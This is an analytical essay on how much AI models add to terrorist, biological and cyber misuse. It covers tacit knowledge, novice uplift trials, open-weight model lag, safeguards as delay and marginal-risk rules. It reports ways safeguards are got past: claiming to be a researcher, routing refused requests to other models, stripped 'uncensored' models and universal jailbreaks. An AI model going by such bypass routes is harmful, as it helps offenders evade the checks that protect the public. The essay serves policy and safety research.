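In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) argued that the internet spreads plenty of technique but is not much use for spreading practical know-how, contrary to the conventional wisdom after the September 11 attacks that terrorists could train online. Kenney used the ancient Greek word *techne* for technique that a manual can set out in explicit steps and that works the same way everywhere, and *mētis* for know-how that comes only from practice and varies from place to place. Mētis is a kind of tacit knowledge.

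*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* draws on five months of interviews with militants, police officers and intelligence analysts in Britain and Spain. It contrasts the medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the petty criminals behind the 2005 London bombings, in which 56 people died. The doctors were better educated but worse at making bombs. The comparison covers only two plots, and it does not isolate the effect of manuals, because two of the 2005 bombers had also trained in Pakistan.

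Even with a better manual, someone who practises by building and testing a bomb may attract the attention of neighbours or the police. For this reason, some militants let their students set one off only on the last day of training.

Mētis also includes local knowledge. Two of the September 11 hijackers had trained and fought abroad, but they struggled to rent a flat in California and learn English, and needed help from local residents. A chatbot could now help with both, and neither request is the kind its safeguards are meant to block.

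Scholars never agreed on how useful online guides were. Conway, Parker and Looney cite numerous academics who thought extremist magazines helped attackers, along with sceptics who pointed out that many of the instructions were wrong. One sceptic, Stenersen, called the internet a "pre-school of jihad rather than a university". According to Capital News Service (2010), Kenney thought better technology would eventually bring extremists more accurate material, though they would still lack practice.

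### What a model adds to a manual

A reader who gets stuck can only go back to the manual. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says the main difference between AI models and earlier sources, such as websites, is that a model can help in real time when something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some models can now give this help through video and audio.

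How much this weakens Kenney's argument depends on the skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. A model can do little to teach muscle memory. It could supply the small adjustments that experienced people rarely write down, because they can be put into words. It could also combine knowledge normally spread across several specialists.

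In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They questioned three models from 2024 and obtained accurate guidance on producing a live virus. Those conversations show that models can describe the work, but not whether a beginner could do it. Brent and McKelvey also point to a Norwegian extremist who managed difficult chemistry to build a bomb. His case is some evidence against Kenney's view, but the attack happened in 2011, so it also shows that a determined person could do such work without an AI model.

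### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the ordinary internet. The tasks, all done on a computer, came from eight sets of difficult biology problems with some relevance to security. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered shorter questions over two months, using models for some and not for others. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

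The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets experts had tried, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most sets, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models.

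The one exception was a long virology problem, for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper it was based on. Novices without models scored 0.58 out of 1 on average and those with models scored 0.53, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the models' advantage because nobody had to search for the right source. 1a3orn's principle of substitution predicts this result, since a good written guide left the models with nothing to add. But this is a single comparison with known flaws. For example, the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions.

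Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards. The researchers looked for such complaints in what participants wrote, so they would have missed any refusal that a participant didn't mention. The questions were also test problems, not requests for a weapon. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how the same models would treat someone with an obviously harmful aim.

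Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may hinder misuse better than a refusal, because determined users who are refused will look elsewhere. Worthless fraud guides already waste criminals' time this way. But a model that deliberately misled people would also waste the time of honest students, who would have no way of knowing they had been misled.

### Novices in a laboratory

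The best evidence on practical work is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. It assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what each task should achieve but not how to do it. Assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

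The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the AI group shows roughly what novices could do with no classifier blocking them, while the internet group shows roughly what they could do if a perfect safeguard kept them from using AI.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

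Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. 69% of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.6.

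### Why paper and bench differ

Newer models cannot explain the gap between the two studies, because both mainly used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end of the study.

The more likely explanation is that participants in the laboratory had to carry out the model's advice by hand and judge by eye whether the cells looked healthy. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

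Novices also have trouble noticing wrong answers. In the DNA assembly task, models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was right about as often. The participants who used the models most did no better at keeping cells alive, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

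Modest help at every step of a long procedure can greatly raise a novice's chance of finishing. If a project has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 80% of the time, the novice will finish 11% of the time. Raising the success rate at each step to 90% raises the chance of finishing to 35%. The gain is this large only if the help extends to every step, and in the Active Site trial it did not extend to the core tasks.

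The trial could understate the danger, because its participants could not study at home and someone with a strong motive might learn to use a model better than they did. It could also overstate the danger, since Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

In smaller trials, newer models have helped more with written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that models made no significant difference to attack plans in a 2024 trial with 15 teams. In 2025, Anthropic found that novices using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about 2.5 times as high on such plans as those using only the internet. Laboratory evidence lags behind. In an eight-person pilot in 2024, Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude. All the participants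 did surprisingly well at some basic tasks, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for simple work.

Newer models may help novices more with laboratory work, but developers still test them mostly on written tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the company's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

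Researchers may also do better to study people with some training than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hughes and colleagues found the same among forum members who could already program.

### A third of answers

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, ran a pilot test in July 2026 to see how models would respond to would-be terrorists. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and found that almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help.

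To judge what was meaningful, the organisation used software to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. The more an answer added to that material, the more it counted. For chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the graders also had to consider whether the answer was accurate. Fifteen models went beyond public sources on these weapons at least once, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

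This is a sensible way to measure marginal uplift, but it compares one text with another. In Kenney's terms, it measures techne. It doesn't test whether a reader could carry out the instructions, and the Active Site trial gives reason not to assume that they could.

Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safety training and complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but they do not account for the overall result. Leaving them out would only lower the share from 33% to about 28%, even if all their answers had counted as meaningful help and every model had answered equally often. The testers also went easy on the models by asking each question only once and never arguing with a refusal.

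Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Campbell and colleagues had found that explanations made refusals more likely, but they compared students who explained themselves with students who gave no reason. An innocent explanation may raise more suspicion than giving no reason, but much less than stating a harmful purpose.

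Models refused most often when asked the kinds of questions developers had presumably expected. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. A terrorist can use that kind of help without a laboratory, so it may be more useful than a recipe.

### Scientists, plots and predictions

All five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved working scientists, unlike the novices in these trials. The scientists had got round the company's ban on users in their countries. Anthropic does not assert that they meant any harm. *The New York Times* headlined its story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but according to the article, the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

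In one case, a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and soon arranged for another company's model to handle the requests that Claude would refuse. This displacement required hardly any effort from the scientists themselves.

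In another case, classifiers on the stronger models limited a bird-flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. This was a success for the safeguard, even though it did not stop the research. A third user had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

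The classifiers had a narrower purpose, to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic reports no novices among its cases, which could mean that the classifiers work, that few novices try, or that Anthropic chose cases involving scientists linked to foreign states because they were more notable. For experts, the company now favours checking who the user is, because the text of a request is not enough to distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project. It says the cases are not evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

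Terrorists have used AI in simpler ways. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. The count does not show how many would have failed without AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

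In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues treat such an attack as still to come. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how a cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen, and examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute. These predictions are not evidence of misuse, but critics can check them.

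### Where no guide is enough

In the simple cost model, a weak written guide makes a safeguard more valuable only if the AI model makes the act easier than the public route does. In Active Site's laboratory, the two routes differed little, and nearly everyone failed either way. For a novice with a mid-2025 model, a safeguard on laboratory advice probably prevented very little. On the computer-based tasks, the AI model helped much more than the public route did, so an effective safeguard would have withheld a lot of help.

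The laboratory gap is likely to grow as models improve. Safeguards against car theft or hacking become less useful when somebody publishes an easier method, but no publication can give readers hands-on practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also notes that AI systems have already planned and run physical experiments, so they could eventually do some of the hands-on work for users.

Hong and colleagues estimate from a pooled model that AI multiplies the success rate on the core tasks by about 1.3, which would raise a rate of 6.6% to 8.7%. A trial of 153 people would almost certainly be too small to detect that increase. Two percentage points would hardly justify inconveniencing honest users to prevent car theft, but they might justify a lot of inconvenience to prevent someone from making a weapon that could start an epidemic.

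Waiting for a trial to prove that safeguards are needed would also take too long. One of the trial's researchers writes in a commentary for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. The researcher still advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because early use gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals of legitimate scientific questions. That is good advice for safeguards against novices, but refusing to explain the basics will do little to stop a trained biologist with a laboratory, who already has most of what a manual leaves out.

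## Open-weight models and the rules on marginal risk

Anthropic could limit the bird-flu researcher to two weak models because every request went through the company's own systems. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up that control, and users can remove their copy's tendency to refuse. If people discover a new way to bypass the model's refusal training, the developer can publish a better version, but users don't have to install it.

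The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only where Z.ai or another host chooses to run them, so the training is the only one of these protections that comes with a downloaded copy.

Guarded models also have weaknesses. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can repair their models for all users at once.

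An offender whose request is refused can switch to an open-weight model if one is capable enough. Until such a model exists, the first model's safeguards still deny the offender some help. Several groups have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of 70 separate problems, ranging from those a data analyst could solve to those that normally take a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

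The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack took 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, better software around the model might get it further without a new release.

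AISI treats the seven-month figure as the weaker of the two because it tested fewer networks than separate problems. The networks also had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not mean that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

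The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so it is fairer to compare costs on tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, where V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker whose task is within the open-weight model's ability might choose it for its price, even if the closed model never refused.

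Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two estimates cover different open-weight models and tests, and closed models had improved in the meantime. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

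Some of the difference may come from the end date each group used. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare today's best open-weight model with the closed models of six or seven months ago. If Epoch AI counted back from the time of writing, its figure includes about two months when GLM-5.3 was already out, and the lag between releases was closer to four or five months.

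The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 in the summer. It found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, which agrees with AISI's four-month lag, and matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, which is a six-month lag. By CAISI's tests, then, open-weight models were closer behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI finds the opposite. Its general index has open-weight models an average of four months behind since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months. Since two competent groups disagree about which lag is longer, a change of a month or two in either lag could easily come from the choice of tests.

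An average lag can also hide an ability that open-weight models lack altogether. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. GLM-5.3 came out a month later and was much stronger. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, more than any earlier open-weight model.

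The lag is longer for someone who uses only an ordinary computer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card caught up with the best models within a year. An offender who rents larger machines doesn't have to wait as long, but the hosting company has a record of the payment.

### Refusals in open-weight models

An open-weight model that firmly refused harmful requests would at least inconvenience people who don't know how to alter it. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Such consistent refusal makes the safeguard more effective, but it also hinders people with honest reasons to ask, including SaferAI.

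CAISI found that the same model, GLM-5.2, helped to develop exploits but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did. The model also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. SaferAI may simply have set tasks that GLM-5.2 was not trained to refuse. CAISI adds that resistance to clever prompts offers little protection when people run the model themselves.

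Most people don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because somebody else has already done it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the hosting site offered more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. The company's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

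The rule is hard to apply because a model that refuses nothing isn't designed for any particular purpose. The developer of a program that strips out refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but thought that offering finished copies to everyone was different. Woodward's argument is stronger for beginners, because an altered model on a popular website is a packaged tool that they can use even if they could not have made it.

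ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days. The number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an earlier survey of 8,608 repositories, also found that their number was growing. Download counts are better evidence of demand than listings of fraud guides on dark-web markets, but they don't measure the number of users, since one automated system can download the same file thousands of times. They also don't show what anyone wanted the model for. Many users are probably just tired of refusals, or write fiction that mainstream models won't help with.

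商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news service, reports that a start-up has launched a paid, altered version of GLM-5.3 for developers who find mainstream models overcautious. The model still won't write child abuse material or encourage self-harm, so even this company has kept some safeguards. If the company runs the model for its customers, the service resembles a booter more than a downloadable model, because it has a payment system and an operator whom the authorities can find.

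### Safeguards as delay

Once an open-weight model can do what a guarded model does, the guarded model's safeguards prevent much less misuse. They have still delayed misuse by the time the open-weight model took to catch up, and that delay helps if people use it to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

Suppose that a new closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, that its safeguards work, and that an open-weight model with the same ability follows after some months. Suppose also that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. The share still exposed when the open-weight model arrives is

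share exposed = 0.5^(lag in months ÷ 3)

A lag of five months leaves about 31% of the systems exposed, and a lag of two months leaves 63%. The table also includes two variations, one in which owners never fix a fifth of the systems and one in which defenders work twice as fast. None of these rates comes from data.

| Lag | Half fixed every 3 months | Same, but a fifth never fixed | Half fixed every 6 weeks |
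|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 70% | 40% |
| 4 months | 40% | 52% | 16% |
| 5 months | 31% | 45% | 10% |
| 7 months | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 10 months | 10% | 28% | 1% |

AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, which by this calculation would raise the share still exposed from 10–25% to 20–40%. Defenders could offset that increase by making repairs faster. The share depends only on the ratio of the lag to the repair time, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the lag. A government that cannot slow down open-weight models in another country may still be able to get hospitals to install updates sooner.

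Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks. That was long enough for it to test its protections and for a few partners to prepare, but far too short for everyone else. At the table's first rate, defenders would fix about 10% of the vulnerable systems in that time.

The calculation favors defenders in some ways. It counts their time from the closed model's release, as if they knew of every flaw that day and had the fix ready. Someone has to find each flaw and write a fix first, and Epoch AI's study of Firefox showed that the fix itself can give an attacker what they need. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. The closed model's safeguards have to hold throughout as well, and Talos's logs of attackers' conversations give some reason to doubt that they do.

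Closed models keep improving too, so safeguards always have newer abilities to withhold. By July 2026, a hacker who could run GLM-5.2 lost little when Opus 4.6 refused to help, but still lost a good deal when Mythos Preview refused. A developer could therefore relax the hacking safeguards on an old model when an open-weight equivalent appears and keep them on its newest one. This would spare students learning cyber defense some refusals, with little added risk.

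### When there is nothing to patch

In the table, if a fifth of systems are never fixed, the exposure after five months rises from 31% to 45%, and no lag, however long, brings it below 20%. Such systems are common. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* points to old networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, which their owners seldom update and may not know they have. The vulnerable Hyundais and Kias were similar. A safeguard on a model delays attacks on such devices but doesn't reduce the number of targets, unless the owners happen to replace the devices.

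Some harms have no fix. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports a finding by the research group AI Forensics that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude images without users having to bypass a safeguard. Nobody can change a woman's face to stop the tools from working on it. A five-month delay would have protected the people whom users would have targeted during that time, which is worthwhile, but it would not have made anyone safer after it ended.

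Defences against biological weapons fall somewhere between these cases. Vaccines and better ventilation would reduce the harm from an outbreak, but they take years to put in place, so a six-month delay would cover only a small part of the time needed.

A lag of a given length protects more against hacking than against most other misuse, and hacking is also where researchers have measured the lag most carefully. It would be a mistake to assume that AISI's figure of about five months means the same protection against misuse involving images or biology.

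### What happened after GLM-5.3

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects predictions of disaster if attackers could download a model like Mythos. One podcast host said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals. Lambert, who writes about open-weight models and favours them, thought GLM-5.3 had reached about Mythos's level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, little seemed to have changed. Lambert concluded that publishing Mythos's parameters in April would have been more or less fine, because it would have sped up existing risks without creating a new kind.

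What some people called "Black October" followed, with a run of critical flaws in widely used software and several large thefts of cryptocurrency. Lambert still mostly holds the earlier view but is nervous about it, and admits that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period of emergency repairs.

Neither month is much of a test. Attackers need time to build something with a new tool, so a quiet September proves little. The flaws disclosed in October are not attacks, and many may have been found by defenders using the same models to find flaws before anyone else did. Lambert sees the strain on security staff as a sign that the system is working. Nobody has shown how many of the flaws or the thefts involved GLM-5.3. Lambert usefully points out that an attacker who has the Firefox exploit must still get people to visit the malicious page and then find a way to profit from their files. Customers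 of exploit kits had to buy visitors for the same reason.

Companies that sell closed models tend to give the loudest warnings about open-weight ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the announcement of GLM-5.3. These companies have a commercial interest in such warnings, but AISI and CAISI, which don't sell models, also found that the gap between open and closed models was only a few months.

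### Giving defenders the stronger model first

A developer can use the lag more deliberately by giving a new model to defenders before anyone else. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release and offered it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

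A vetted defender can use the model's full ability while everyone else waits, without having to persuade a safeguard that the work is legitimate.

It is hard to say how much damage the programme prevented. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 flaws found, but each still needed a fix. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. Chmura expected attackers to make more use of known flaws that owners had not patched, and early access to a model that is better at finding bugs does not address those flaws.

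Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that governments no longer believed anyone could keep strong hacking abilities from criminals. The argument was right about the long run but premature in June. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 found it still well behind the strongest closed American models, and GLM-5.3 did not appear until August. Two more months of restricted access would have been useful to anyone who spent them preparing for attacks.

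Z.ai objected to who gets chosen, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be open to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software, not just to partners of a few closed-model companies. This is a real problem because small teams maintain a lot of software that everyone else depends on. Even a well-known company like Hugging Face fell back on a Chinese open-weight model during the July break-in (Fortune, 2026). That model, GLM-5.2, refused nothing in SaferAI's test.

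Even so, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before the public, so the company evidently sees some value in a head start. It disagrees with Anthropic about whether that head start should last two weeks or several months, and about what happens afterwards.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues more broadly for openness, saying that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. Both have a point, depending on the defender. Hugging Face had staff who could set up a model during a break-in. Most hospitals would have to wait for a supplier to do it, so the months between a vetted release and a public one matter more to them than the right to download the model.

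Giving more vetted organisations access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more places to steal that access from. One criminal has already attacked some 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model.

### Marginal risk as a test

The idea behind most rules on this subject is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Its best-known statement is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who were writing about whether developers should publish their models' parameters. They thought that most studies of misuse showed only that a model could help with something harmful, which is also true of a search engine. They proposed six steps for a proper assessment:

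1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fifth step goes beyond 1a3orn's principle of substitution, which considers only whether the help is available elsewhere. A model might add a lot to a danger that a cheap repair would remove, or a little to a danger that nobody can fix. The immobilizer update and the faces in fake nude images are examples of the two extremes.

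Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. They judged that open models added little to automated searches for software flaws at the time, and that defenders could use the same tools. For sexual images of real people, they judged that open models added considerably to the harm and that good defences were hard to find. Their judgement about sexual images has held up well. Their judgement about software flaws was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date at the fourth step, since GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts in an Anthropic test cited by Stokel-Walker. Whether it is also out of date at the fifth step depends on how quickly flaws are repaired, as the table suggests.

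A practical weakness of the framework is that it requires evidence of what a model adds, which can be as slow to collect as Active Site's was. Someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. Requiring developers to prove that the added risk is small would rule out nearly every strong model, while requiring critics to prove that it is large would allow nearly all of them.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

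AI companies have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. These policies define levels of dangerous capability and list the safeguards the company will have in place before a model reaches them. Versions from 2024 and 2025 also covered the possibility that another developer would reach one of these levels first without safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

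Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a comparable clause. If another company passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

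Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific and did not list conditions as OpenAI had. It said that such measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 built a comparison with existing tools into its definition of critical risk. A model met the definition only if it would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophes. If another tool already enabled the same catastrophe, the model would not qualify, and the strictest measures would not apply.

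These clauses fit the first section's model of effort, in which a safeguard prevents nothing once the public route is as easy as using the AI model. OpenAI's version is the most careful of the four because it requires a public announcement, which lets outsiders dispute the claim that circumstances have changed. They would have good reason to examine that claim, because the company gains customers if it decides that its safeguards are no longer needed.

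A developer would also have to establish which of its own models the competitor's model can replace, and for which uses. GLM-5.3's release might justify letting an older Claude or GPT model answer questions about known software flaws. It would not justify relaxing safeguards much for Mythos, or for biology, where nobody has shown that an open-weight model helps as much. Nor would it justify ending account bans and monitoring, which catch offenders who stay with a guarded model out of habit or because it works better.

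### Small steps and total risk

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that the baseline resets after every release. Suppose each new model raises expected harm by 5% over the level just before its release. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, and every model passes the test, but after 15 releases the expected harm has doubled.

A related problem can arise without a series of steps if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can say that its own model adds no risk because withdrawing it would leave the other available, even though withdrawing both would greatly reduce the risk. The clauses that let a company act when a competitor is about to pass a danger level make this worse, since each company could cite the other before either had released anything.

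Supporters of the test can answer that if a safeguard prevents nothing, keeping it because total risk is high does not lower that risk, and it leaves more incident responders and students learning cyber defence without help. On this view, high total risk is a reason for better defences and for rules that bind every developer, and ineffective refusals by one company are a poor substitute for either.

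That answer is right about a single refusal but does not address the decision to release a model. The first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability cannot argue that the ability was already available, so the marginal-risk test can restrain that developer, but only if the model adds a lot of risk at once. A long series of releases that each add a little risk would pass the test, even if the total increase were large.

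One remedy is to measure risk from a fixed starting point. OpenAI's 2025 framework did this in its definition of high biological risk, which compared a novice using the model with a novice who had the tools available in 2021. Under a fixed baseline, 15 small increases in risk eventually add up to a large one, and the fifteenth developer cannot justify its model by comparing it with the fourteenth developer's. The framework used a moving baseline to decide whether safeguards could be relaxed. This combination is sensible because the fixed baseline captures the total increase in risk, while the moving one allows for safeguards that stop working as circumstances change.

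A company that uses a fixed baseline can see that total risk has risen, but it cannot bring that risk down alone. Governments could, but US policy so far leaves out the models that move the baseline most. The voluntary framework that the White House introduced in August 2026 provides for safety checks on certain closed models before release, but it reportedly does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web. 商傳媒 adds that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, considers China's rules stricter about political content and social stability than about hacking or biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so the release could not be judged even against voluntary commitments.
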